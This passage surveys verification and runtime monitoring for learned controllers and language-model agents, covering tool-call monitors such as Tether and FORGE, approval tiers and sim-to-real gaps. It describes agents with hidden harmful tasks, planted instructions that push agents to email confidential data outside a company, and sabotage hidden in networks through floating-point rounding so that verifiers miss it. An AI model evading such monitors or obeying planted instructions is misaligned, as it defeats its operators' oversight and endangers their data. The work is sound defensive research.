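Engineers can write down $h$ for a tank, but for complicated systems they often train a neural network to represent it. A good fit on sampled states is not enough, because one bad state can be the exit through which the system leaves the safe set. The proof has to show that $h$ is negative at every unsafe state and at least 0 at every permitted starting state. For every state $x$ in a box around the safe set, it must also show that

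$$h(x) < 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{u} \left[\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u)\right] + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0$$

Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to check that wherever the system is still safe, some available action keeps it safe. If the action enters the equations linearly and its permitted values form a polytope (a shape with flat sides), the verifier only has to check the corners. It must also bound the gradient $\nabla h$, so it adds the gradient calculation to the network and bounds the result like any other output.

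Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) point out in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact checks of this kind are hard to scale to many state variables and deep networks. They include the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that training pushes the controller towards passing the check. For a drone model with ten state variables, this took under ten minutes, not counting compilation. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of corner cases in each check from more than $10^{30}$ to 1,024.

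The certificate proves contraction, meaning that any two paths of the system move closer together over time. It applies only while both paths remain inside the certified region, and it does not prove that they will stay there. To guarantee that the drone never crosses a given limit, an operator would still need a barrier function or a similar proof.

### Choosing between the mechanisms

| Mechanism | When it acts | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
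|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | During training | Operation resembles training | None for neural policies; average cost is measured |
| Tail-risk constraint | During training | The same, with enough episodes to measure the tail | None for neural policies; average cost of the worst episodes is measured |
| Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning | Removes actions before training and keeps them out afterwards | The abstract model contains every relevant risk, with correct figures | Risk over the whole mission stays below the limit |
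| Adaptive policy shaping | In operation, after an attack hits a critical server | The defender sees the hit | None |
| Shield | At every action | The game model is correct and the state is visible | The system stays in the winning region |
| Runtime assurance | In operation, before the system can leave the recoverable set | The monitor and backup controller are correct and out of the attacker's reach | The system stays in the recoverable set |
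| Barrier filter | At every action | The plant's equations and the barrier function are correct | The system stays in the safe set |

A plant operator can combine constrained training with runtime assurance or a barrier filter. The runtime assurance or filter would provide the guarantee, and the training could make the policy approach the limit less often. The intervention rate is worth recording because a plant that runs on its backup controller for most of the day is safe but gets little benefit from the learned one.

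## How are the tool calls of language-model agents bounded?

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never propose a forbidden action. These models are far larger than any network in the verification competitions, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{5000}$ forms. Most models also pick their words partly at random, so a proof would have to cover every answer the model might give.

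A designer can instead assume that the model may propose any action, and verify the software that decides which proposals to carry out. Dantas and colleagues rate this kind of runtime checking as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

A shield works in a similar way, but it needs a model of the attacker and the network, because an action that is harmless now can make a later violation unavoidable. Software can enforce a rule such as "never send secret data outside the company" without such a model. It only has to check the proposed action and what has happened so far, because refusing to send is always possible and never breaks the rule.

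### What a reference monitor has to do

Security engineers call this software a reference monitor, a term that goes back to a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every action before the action takes effect.
- Nothing it controls can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If an agent has two ways to isolate a host and the monitor checks only one, a proof about the monitor does not cover the other. If the agent can edit the rule file, the proof covers rules that may no longer be in force. A proof is feasible only if the last requirement is met, and that requirement rules out using a second language model as the monitor.

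The command filter in Koutidis and colleagues' remediation agent is small, but it ignores earlier events, which often determine whether a command is appropriate.

### Rules on calls, on history and on data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent runs the same upload command twice. A company wants to keep its server inventory off an outside site, api.github.com. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload a harmless status report to that site.

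| Step | Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

A rule that evaluates each call separately cannot produce these decisions, because steps 1 and 3 are identical and the rule has to allow both or deny both. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, evaluates requests this way. Such rules work well when the action alone decides the case, as with "never delete a backup".

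A rule that checks earlier calls can distinguish the two uploads. For example, it could forbid uploading a file if an earlier command copied the inventory into it. Amazon's Dogwood adds temporal logic to Cedar for such rules. They work well when the condition is a recorded event, such as an operator's approval in the last ten minutes. They are awkward for tracking data, because a rule has to describe the route the data took. If the inventory goes through an intermediate file, the rule must include that file too, and each longer route needs another rule. A broader rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a new report made from a public template.

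Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, attaches a label to each file and updates it whenever data moves. This is called information-flow control. The labels have an order,

$$\text{Public} \sqsubseteq \text{Internal} \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive} \sqsubseteq \text{Secret}$$

and the join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the stricter one. Let $\sigma(f)$ be the label of file $f$, and let $T$ be the label of everything the agent has read into its own working text. Leaving out labels for folders, the main updates are:

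- Copying $f$ to $g$ sets $\sigma(g)$ to $\sigma(f)$.
- Reading $f$ into the agent's text sets $T$ to $T \sqcup \sigma(f)$.
- Writing to $g$ from the agent's text sets $\sigma(g)$ to $\sigma(g) \sqcup T$.

In the example, the agent may upload $f$ to the outside site only if

$$T \sqcup \sigma(f) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

Step 2 gives the report the inventory's label, so step 3 fails the test. Step 3 would still fail after any number of intermediate copies, because each copy keeps the label. If the agent then copied a public template over the report, the report's label would return to Public and the upload would be allowed again.

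Copying the inventory leaves $T$ unchanged, because the contents never reach the model. If the agent prints the inventory to its screen instead, $T$ becomes Sensitive, and from then on the agent cannot upload even a public file. The restriction covers public files too because the monitor cannot detect which parts of the model's input the model is using.

### How Tether learns what a command does

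An agent with a command line can run a script whose effects are hard to predict from the command's text. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network. A proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether translates the recorded calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks each action against the rules. If they all pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. If any fails, it discards the changes.

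The translation over-approximates data flow. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing data from A, even if the script wrote only the date. This can cause false alarms, but it doesn't miss real flows.

This method is less useful for the actions of a network defender. A copy of the file system shows what a script does to local files but cannot show what happens to a factory when a controller goes offline. The command to isolate a host would appear only as a network request. The proxy could hold that request and check it against a rule, which someone who knows the factory would have to write.

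### What Tether caught

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do software or system-administration work. In some runs, the agent also had a hidden harmful task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a second language model to review proposed commands. They ran Auto Mode with its default instructions, then again with Tether's rules added.

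| Monitor | Attacks stopped, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms | Attacks stopped, LinuxArena | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs in which the monitor blocked something. Tether stopped all 344 attacks, which is a strong result, but the 344 include only runs whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that depended on services they could not imitate. They separately analysed runs that used background processes or databases, and runs where the harm lay in the content of a file.

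The main test excluded a large share of runs. The paper reports that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. In another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, Tether could intervene only by blocking background processes and databases altogether. The paper does not specify whether these are shares of all runs or only of those outside the main test. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the blanket ban, which would probably stop a lot of ordinary work.

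The false-alarm rates may also be too low. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to draft the rules, tried them on benchmark runs, and revised them until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs. They report no test on new tasks. They also set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description, which an operator would have to do for every kind of job. Because an agent in a recorded run cannot react to a refusal, the replay does not show how many tasks an agent would still have finished.

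### What the Lean proofs establish

Tether's rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs use, so nobody has to translate the rules from one to the other.

Some of the proofs are about the rule language, so they hold for any rules an operator writes in it. Adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing refusal. Other rules cannot bypass a rule set marked as required. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves all the labels unchanged.

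Other proofs concern the 24 rules in the experiments and establish seven properties. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's text. The main argument is an induction over the agent's actions:

1. At the start, $T$ is at most Sensitive.
2. Only two kinds of action can raise $T$: reading a file, and receiving data from the network.
3. The rules allow these only if the label of the incoming data is at most Sensitive.
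4. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so $T$ stays within the limit after every allowed action.

The proof therefore covers runs of any length, while the reachability proofs for neural controllers covered only a fixed number of steps. It is short because it includes neither the model nor the network. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, which is safe because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

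The proofs do not cover the translation from system calls to actions. If Tether records a copy incorrectly, the file gets the wrong label, and the theorems still hold for that wrong label. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways, and comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones. They found and fixed errors, but these tests do not prove the translation correct. The operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the proxy must also work correctly. Together they are far too large for the complete analysis Anderson had in mind, so only the part of Tether that applies the rules meets his third requirement.

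### Tracking influence through an agent's messages

Tether follows data through files. Many agents instead call ready-made tools such as "send email", so a monitor has to track what influenced each call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph and links each event to the later ones it may have influenced.

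Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, then reads a confidential file, and then tries to send an email outside the company. Let $\text{Tainted}(e)$ mean that untrusted text may have influenced event $e$. Two rules define it:

$$\text{Untrusted}(e) \Rightarrow \text{Tainted}(e)$$

$$\text{DependsOn}(e, e') \wedge \text{Tainted}(e') \Rightarrow \text{Tainted}(e)$$

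The second rule refers to itself, so it follows influence through any number of messages, including messages between agents. A similar pair defines $\text{HasSecret}$, and the ban is then a single line:

$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a) \Rightarrow \text{Deny}(a)$$

A Datalog check on a finite set of facts always finishes, and the median check in FORGE took less than a millisecond. FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and the facts in its graph are correct. Palumbo and colleagues assume both conditions but do not prove them for the agents they tested. The same doubt applies to Tether's translation of system calls.

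FORGE assumes that everything in a model's prompt may have influenced its reply, so under strict rules one untrusted document blocks every important action that follows. Palumbo and colleagues measured this effect using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. In every configuration below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

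| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance rules check whether the user asked for the action's effect and where its target came from, so an agent can still pay a bill after reading an untrusted message. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under these rules as under the strict ones, with little difference in security. The attack success rates in the table include some attacks in which FORGE blocked every harmful call the agent attempted. Without those, the rates fall to 0.3% for the strict rules and 0.2% for the provenance rules. The remaining successful attacks concerned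 the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

A security agent could hardly work under the strict rules, because attackers write part of almost everything it reads. A log entry can contain a web address, file name or email subject that an attacker chose. With provenance rules, an operator could require the agent to identify the host it isolates from the field where the detection software records the machine's identity, and never from free text elsewhere in the log.

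In another test, five cooperating agents searched a US database of drug labels, and each session needed a supervisor's approval before its first search. When the rule was only in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised searches over 15 trials. When FORGE enforced it, they made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct. FORGE refused 40 searches, each time with a message about what was missing, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it. A refusal disrupts an agent's work little if the agent has a permitted way to reach its goal and the refusal message describes it.

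### Four gates written by hand

A monitor can be much simpler than Tether or FORGE. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short checks for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Before a call changes the booking database, each check reads the database and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. One check blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid.

These tools carry out any well-formed request, even when the airline's rules forbid it. In 78% of the failures by an agent using GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error, so the log looked like that of a successful run.

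The gates raised the share of tasks passed from 29.6% to 42.0%. A new run of the same tasks with three times as many trials showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent passed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the pass rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

The gain for the weaker model, GPT-4o mini, is hard to interpret for the same reason as the NOMOS airline results, because an agent that never changed a booking could pass up to 48% of the tasks. GPT-4o mini passed fewer than that even with the gate, so its improvement may mean only that it made fewer changes. GPT-5.2's 71.6% is more persuasive on this point because it is well above what an agent could achieve by refusing alone. FORGE did better still on the same airline tasks, raising the average pass rate across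 three recent models from 74.7% to 81.5%.

Reddy and colleagues also checked every refusal against the benchmark's correct solution. The audit covered five gates, including one they left out of the final set.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
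| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

All five gates are deterministic, so they apply their rules consistently even when a rule is bad. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. It was the only gate whose removal lowered the pass rate, but the drop was just 2 points, so the attribution is uncertain.

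The gates also let a call through if they crash. This avoids false refusals in a benchmark, but a plant operator would want a crashed gate to block the call, because otherwise any fault in the gate removes the limit.

In the retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden requests, and gates did not help. This suggests that some checks are better placed in the tools themselves. For example, if the software that isolates hosts requires a valid approval, every program that calls it needs one, and nobody has to show that the monitor covers every route to that software.

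### Approval tiers in a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's alerts and responds to them. An agent that works there needs some authority to act, since an intruder can spread while an analyst is busy. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe this authority as a ladder. Each rung $k$ consists of

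$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}},\; \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}},\; \mathcal{G}_k)$$

where the two $\mathcal{T}$ sets contain the tools the agent may use to look things up and to change things, and $\mathcal{G}_k$ contains the checks it cannot bypass, such as approvals and rollback rules. Drafting a change and applying it are separate permissions. After reviewing 185 sources, Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that search and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations.

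*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure before it happens. The learned policy chooses among five investigative steps, and a mask prevents it from giving a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. On recorded attacks, 91% of its detections were correct, and it found 87% of the malicious events. The median time from detection to human approval was 6.3 seconds. That hardly gives an analyst time to read the evidence, so the figure is more informative about the software than about human oversight.

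The design of Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, sends responses with a high expected impact to an analyst and carries out the others automatically, after a dry run and with a way to roll them back. It ranks responses by

$$0.7 \times \text{containment} - 0.3 \times \text{business impact}$$

with both quantities between 0 and 1. Isolating a finance workstation scores $0.7 \times 0.92 - 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.599$. Isolating a plant controller might contain an intrusion completely and have the worst possible impact, and would still score 0.4, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. The separate impact threshold is therefore essential. Roy and Singh's small demonstration covers the reasoning and ranking for one incident, so it is no evidence that the threshold or the rollback works.

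Impact is an estimate, and an attacker or a faulty asset list can distort it. Whether an action can be undone is often easier to establish in advance. An operator could start from a table like this one:

| Action | How to undo it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs, look up a host | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Block an outside address | Remove the block | Automatic, expires after a few hours |
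| Quarantine a file | Put it back | Automatic |
| Isolate an office laptop or disable an ordinary account | Reconnect or re-enable it | Automatic, up to a fixed number per hour |
| Dismiss an alert | Reopen it, if somebody notices | Automatic, with a sample reviewed by analysts |
| Kill a process on a server | Restart it, though unsaved work is lost | Approval |
| Delete a file or restore a host from backup | May be impossible | Approval |
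| Isolate a plant controller | Reconnect it, though physical damage remains | Approval |

The same command isolates a laptop or a controller, so the monitor needs a trustworthy list of which machines are controllers. The hourly limit matters because mistakenly isolating 500 laptops would stop the company from working, while isolating one is only a nuisance. To enforce this limit, the monitor must keep track of earlier calls rather than check each call separately.

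Setting a timer does not make every action reversible. In the tank example, the water overflows 400 seconds after the controller is cut off with its valve open. If the isolation ended automatically after 300 seconds, the tank would not yet have overflowed, but a second isolation straight afterwards would make it overflow in 100 seconds. The monitor would have to enforce a pause between isolations long enough for the water to go down, and only a plant engineer could determine how long.

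### Harm that breaks no rule

A monitor cannot stop a harmful action that its rules allow. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a fault into it, and the system calls look the same as those for a useful edit. In a security operations centre, the most damaging example is probably dismissing a real alert. The agent needs permission to dismiss alerts to do its job, and whether a dismissal is right depends on the evidence.

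A language model can read the evidence, so it is a natural second check. Sistla and colleagues' comparison is a poor guide to how well this works, because it includes only attacks that Tether can model and omits those where reading the content matters most. Even so, on LinuxArena, a model-based judge with Tether's rules in its instructions missed only two of 145 attacks and raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether. On the other benchmark, it missed 35 of 199 attacks and raised far more false alarms. Its verdict on the same run could also change between attempts, which makes it hard to guarantee how it will perform on the next case.

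The two kinds of check can be combined without weakening the proofs, provided the judge can only block actions. An action then runs only if both checks allow it, so everything the rules forbid stays blocked, however badly the judge performs. If the judge can also overrule a refusal, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Requiring both checks to allow an action can increase false alarms. With false-alarm rates of 5.0% and 1.7%, as on LinuxArena, up to 6.7% of harmless runs would be interrupted.

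### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day, one of which is malicious. A monitor that stops every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 5.0% interrupts the malicious run and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes about two and a half hours a day. The reviewers will also learn that nearly every interrupted run is harmless, and may then allow the malicious one by mistake.

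Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from agents changing protected system files that their task did not mention, and seven came from agents contacting unlisted hosts. Many operators would want to be asked about both. The remaining 17 came mostly from broad searches that opened secret files, and are a consequence of monitoring system calls. Counting only those 17, the false-alarm rate over both benchmarks is 1.1% instead of 4.7%.

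Refusals can also do harm when nobody reviews them. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent repeated the blocked request until the run ended, and failed all five trials. A coding agent stuck this way wastes some computer time, but if a monitor wrongly refuses to let a defender isolate a laptop, the intruder stays connected until someone notices. Operators therefore need a time limit on every pending approval and a named person who takes over when it runs out. If they also recorded whether each refusal was right, as Reddy and colleagues did, they would discover a rule like the baggage gate within a few dozen cases.

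## Does a proof about a model hold for the real system?

Every proof described so far is about models of the network, the attacker, and the arithmetic inside the policy. A defender runs on real machines, where any of these models can be wrong.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, divides the difference between a model and the real system into two gaps. The virtualisation gap arises because simulated hosts, users and attackers behave differently from real ones. The modelling gap arises from fitting a network into the form that reinforcement learning needs. For example, one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of data, but the policy gets a short list of numbers. Real machines also run hundreds of processes at once with no common clock, and the model has to divide this activity into turns.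 A proof about the model is subject to both gaps, so it may not hold for the real system.

### Moving a defender off the simulator

Few studies have measured the gap. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original CybORG report as finding that policies trained in the simulator succeeded 66% of the time on a matching emulator, a network of virtual machines with real software. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the failure came from the move, since the policies may sometimes have failed in the simulator too. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), attack agents' win rate fell from 60.5% where they had trained to 45.2% when they were moved to another platform, though it didn't fall between closely matched environments.

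The best evidence on defenders comes from the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a practice network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on 37 virtual machines in the range. An automated attacker had two hours to take over machines. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each machine that the attacker held or the defender disabled added to the defender's penalty, in proportion to the machine's importance.

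The table gives average costs while scripted users were active on the network. One version of the attacker explored widely, and the other went straight for a payroll server.

| Defender | Cost, exploring attacker | Part due to the defence | Cost, direct attacker | Part due to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
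| Trained policy | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Trained policy, with 1% alert errors in training | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

The first trained policy did worse than no defender, and nearly nine-tenths of its penalty came from its own actions. It had been trained on a model in which alerts were never wrong. On the range, with users active, each type of alert had on average a 3.3% chance of being false at each step. Adding 1% errors to the alerts in training cut the penalty by 40% against one attacker and 56% against the other.

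Against the direct attacker, even the improved policy did worse than doing nothing. This result depends partly on the costs the researchers assigned to damage, and they estimate that attacks would have to cost about 30% more before any of the agents was worth using there. Only five people took part, so the human scores are rough. The researchers also didn't measure how far off the simulator's predictions were. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the training software, notes that such comparisons have little precedent.

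Nyberg and colleagues also list what went wrong during the experiments, and several items contradict what a designer would normally assume:

- Commands to machines sometimes failed because a queue was full, although the model assumed that they always worked.
- In an early version, blocking a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it.
- Scripted users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down.
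- By mistake, the machine where the attacker started had no sensor, so the defender could never fully remove the attacker. In the simulator it could.
- Alerts about connections to other parts of the network never reached the defender in any run.

Any of these could invalidate a shield. The safe strategy for the five-host game isolates the database and relies on it staying isolated, but a well-meaning employee with access to the power button can undo that. The missing sensor went unnoticed for the whole evaluation, even though the researchers controlled nearly everything on the network.

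Hicks and colleagues recommend checking that a simulator's observations, actions and state changes match those of real software. An easier check is to run the attacker with no defender. Nyberg and colleagues had credited their defenders for the attacker's poor results until they ran this check and found that the attack software had stopped working properly. They then ran the attacker alone at the start of each day.

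Training on the target network avoids the simulator. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender in three days on an emulated network of eight hosts, with about half the losses of two standard methods. But a proof would still need a model of the network, and the only model this system produces is a neural network learned from its own experience.

### A shield for a range of probabilities

Engineers may know which outcomes an action can have without knowing how likely each one is. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield that is safe for every probability in a range. They sample each action many times, calculate an interval for each probability, and compute the shield using the worst values the intervals allow.

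The shield keeps a budget $y$, the probability of breaking the rule that the policy may still use up. The policy proposes an action $a$ and assigns a budget $v(s')$ to each state $s'$ that could follow. The shield permits this if

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \le y$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the probabilities that fit the intervals. A state in which the rule is already broken needs a budget of 1. Any other state needs at least the risk that remains under the safest policy and the worst probabilities.

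Each hour, the defender in the earlier example can either restore a server safely or monitor it with a 1% risk of losing it. A shield with a 5% threshold for each decision let it monitor forever. With a 5% budget for the whole run, each hour of monitoring uses up about one percentage point, so the shield permits five hours of monitoring and then allows only Restore. If the 1% is only an estimate from trials, the shield has to use the upper end of its confidence interval, here a 95% interval.

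| Trials of monitoring | Losses | Highest plausible risk | Hours of monitoring permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.4% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 4 |
| Risk known exactly | – | 1.0% | 5 |

Larger models need more data, because all the intervals have to be right at once. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, 95% confidence overall requires 99.995% confidence in each interval. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on a transition's failure rate would be 1.05%, compared with 0.37% if that transition were the only uncertain one.

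Under some technical conditions, this shield avoids the conflict that Heck and colleagues found between guaranteeing a risk limit and not interfering with safe policies, because the policy must assign risk budgets in advance. In the earlier example with two servers and a 50% limit, a policy that gambles only on server A assigns a budget of 100% to A and 0% to B. The shield then blocks any gamble on B. A vendor's finished policy doesn't assign these budgets, so an engineer would have to add a rule for doing so, and a poor rule could make the shield block safe behaviour.

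In tests on a media-streaming task and two games, the robust shields stayed within the risk limit, while shields built from simple estimates often exceeded it when samples were few. The robust shields' caution lowered the reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals from small samples were too wide to build any shield.

The method accounts for having too few samples, but not for samples taken under unrepresentative conditions. If Nyberg and colleagues had measured false alerts only while no users were active, they would have got a narrow interval around 1.7%, about half the 3.3% that occurred with users. Sampling also cannot rule out an event that has never happened, so the method needs a list of possible events or a minimum probability for each. An attacker with a technique that has not been used before can violate both assumptions. Attackers also change their habits after the sampling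 ends, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games against an opponent to future work.

### When an assumption fails during operation

Some assumptions are simple enough for software to check continuously. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a mine pump. The pump must run after high water ($w$), to prevent flooding, and must stop after methane ($g$), to prevent an explosion. With $p$ for "the pump runs", the rules are

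$$\Box\,(w \Rightarrow \bigcirc p), \qquad \Box\,(g \Rightarrow \bigcirc \neg p)$$

The two rules conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the designer assumes $\Box\,\neg(w \wedge g)$, that they never do. If they do, an ordinary shield has no permitted action left. The repair method works as follows:

1. A monitor compares events with the assumptions and pauses the policy when one fails.
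2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep all its rules.
4. If it cannot, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment would defeat the system, and the learning program weakens the rules in response.
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield.

In the mine, the first rule becomes $\Box\,(w \wedge \neg g \Rightarrow \bigcirc p)$, so methane takes priority over water. The check in step 3 is also useful before deployment. When the researchers added a requirement that high water always clears eventually, the tool showed that this was impossible if methane could persist forever. They had to assume that methane-free periods long enough for pumping keep recurring.

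Georgescu and colleagues trained policies in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, then ran them where it failed. A policy with a fixed shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run and in none of the later ones. When the shield was repaired, the policy succeeded in all the later runs with almost the same reward. The success rates of two constrained-training methods, one of them Lagrangian, fell from 100% to about 1%, which shows that a constraint learned in training can fail almost completely when conditions change. A run counted as a success if it followed the repaired rules, so the mine could stay flooded while methane was present.

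A security team would need to use this method carefully, because it reacts only after an assumption has failed, and pausing a network defender then gives the intruder time. An attacker who learned which events trigger a repair could also cause them deliberately to weaken the rules. An operator could reduce this danger by designating some rules that the software may never weaken, and handing control to a person if every possible repair would weaken one of them. Georgescu and colleagues have not tested their method against adversaries.

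The monitor also has to be able to observe the failure. It can detect that an isolated host is still sending traffic, but not that an approval came from someone using a stolen password.

### Networks that compute differently from their proofs

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function of exact real numbers, while processors round after almost every operation. Suppose the margin by which "monitor" outscores "isolate" is

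$$m = 2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} - 0.5$$

The exact value of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} - 0.5$ is 0.5, so the policy monitors the machine. The common 32-bit format holds 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$ = 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Working from left to right, the processor gets $2^{24} - 2^{24} - 0.5 = -0.5$, and the policy isolates the machine. If the processor subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 0.5. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

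Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide sabotage in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on the same graphics processor throughout, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. All eight verifiers tested missed the sabotage that depended on precision. They included β-CROWN, part of the method behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN.

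Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such sums, but rounding may still matter without sabotage. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the discrepancies as large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a less serious problem for one cautious type of certifier, which uses an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change to prove that small changes to an image leave its label the same. On three normally trained networks, Murray's search found no ordinary test image with a false certificate at the usual size of change. False certificates existed only for changes of about two millionths or less.

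The result was different when Murray assumed that an attacker sets the weights. Adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic hardly affected accuracy, but it produced false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified images on one network and 7.9% of certified images on another. Rounding is therefore a bigger worry for a downloaded policy than for one the operator trained. It also matters more for exact verifiers, which can certify a policy whose margin is barely above zero.

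There are several remedies:

- Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires the margin to exceed that as well. It takes milliseconds per input and costs few certificates on most of the networks tested, but covers only simple layered networks with functions such as ReLU.
- *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests quantised networks, which use coarser numbers and can avoid floating-point arithmetic.
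- An engineer can fix the order and precision of every operation and verify exactly that calculation. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then reliable for the deployed network.

*TAO* (2025) warns that removing such variation from large systems slows them down and takes engineering effort. This matters little for a network-defense model with 6,372 weights, which can do its calculations in a fixed order on a single processor thread.

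### What a change to the system undoes

Retraining voids a proof about the policy but not a shield or a tool-call monitor, because neither depends on the policy's weights. Other changes can affect all three:

| Change | Proof about the policy | Shield | Tool-call monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new model | Redo | Still valid | Still valid |
| New processor, software library or batch size | Redo, unless the proof allows for rounding | Still valid | Still valid |
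| New host or connection | Redo if it affects the policy's inputs or the environment model | Recompute, unless the model already allowed for it | Check that the monitor still sees every action |
| New command for the defender | Redo | Recompute | Write and check a rule for it |
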